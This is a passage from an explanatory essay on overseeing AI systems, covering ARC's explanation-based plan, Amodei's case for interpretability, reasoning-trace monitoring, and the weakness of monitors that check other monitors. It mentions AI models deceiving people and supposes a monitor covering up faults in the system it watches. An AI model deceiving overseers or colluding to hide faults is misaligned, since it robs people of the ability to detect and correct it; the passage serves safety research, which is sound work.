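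Christiano says that ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be right, is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than an even chance, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the result. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for networks trained on real-world data. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because he sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods for keeping AI under control will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. These estimates are personal judgements, and Christiano treats the plan as a backup even though he has good reason to be hopeful about it.

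### The case for understanding models first

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues instead in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people need to understand AI models before the models become too powerful. He expects such systems to be central to the economy and national security, and considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

Amodei argues that if a system might be deceiving people, its behaviour is poor evidence that it isn't. Testing for deception by talking to a model, he says, is like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He wants something like a brain scan for AI, which could reveal a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive, before they cause harm. Developers could scan a model, correct it and scan it again.

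Such a scan was far off when he wrote the essay in 2025. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems within five to ten years. He also warned that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive before then, in 2026 or 2027.

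Much of this is an argument for looking inside models, which a machine could do as well as a person. ARC's researchers agree that studying behaviour isn't enough, but they don't think a person has to understand what a program finds. But Amodei gives another reason to look inside models, and this one does require human understanding. He says that without clear evidence of dangerous behaviour, it is hard to win support for addressing it. A legislator or a company's board might not act on an unexplained alarm, especially if shutting down the system would be expensive.

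Overseers also still depend on one kind of explanation in human terms, the *readable reasoning* that many AI models write step by step before they answer. A person or another AI system can monitor this text for signs of trouble. The text may not accurately reflect the computation that produced the answer, but it can reveal plans that the answer alone wouldn't. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning. So for the most capable models, oversight without human-readable explanations is still mostly a research goal.

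### Who checks the machine that checks

Most of these methods put a program between people and the system they oversee. If the program is a proof checker, people can inspect it, because it only has to apply a fixed set of rules. If it is a large neural network, it may be as hard to understand as the system it monitors, and adding another network to check it raises the same problem.

More monitors can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 1%. But if they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same faults, in which case the second adds nothing. Two monitors trained on similar data by similar methods will probably both miss somewhere between 1% and 10%. The 1% figure also assumes that neither monitor covers up faults in the system it is watching.

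People can test a monitor by planting known faults and counting how many it reports, as London would recommend. They could also use anomaly detection to check whether the monitor reports "no problem" for the same reasons as in trusted cases. But planted faults may not resemble the ones that matter, and anomaly detection isn't reliable enough yet. Christiano expects that monitoring will at some point fail because people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI system points it out. They would then be unable to tell real warnings from false alarms.

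Checking the machinery doesn't establish whether the bank's owners chose the right past decisions to trust or the right rules for the monitor to enforce. If the network has always penalised applicants from one district, and nobody noticed this when choosing the trusted cases, the penalty counts as a normal reason for refusal, and even a perfect anomaly detector would not flag the next refusal based on it.
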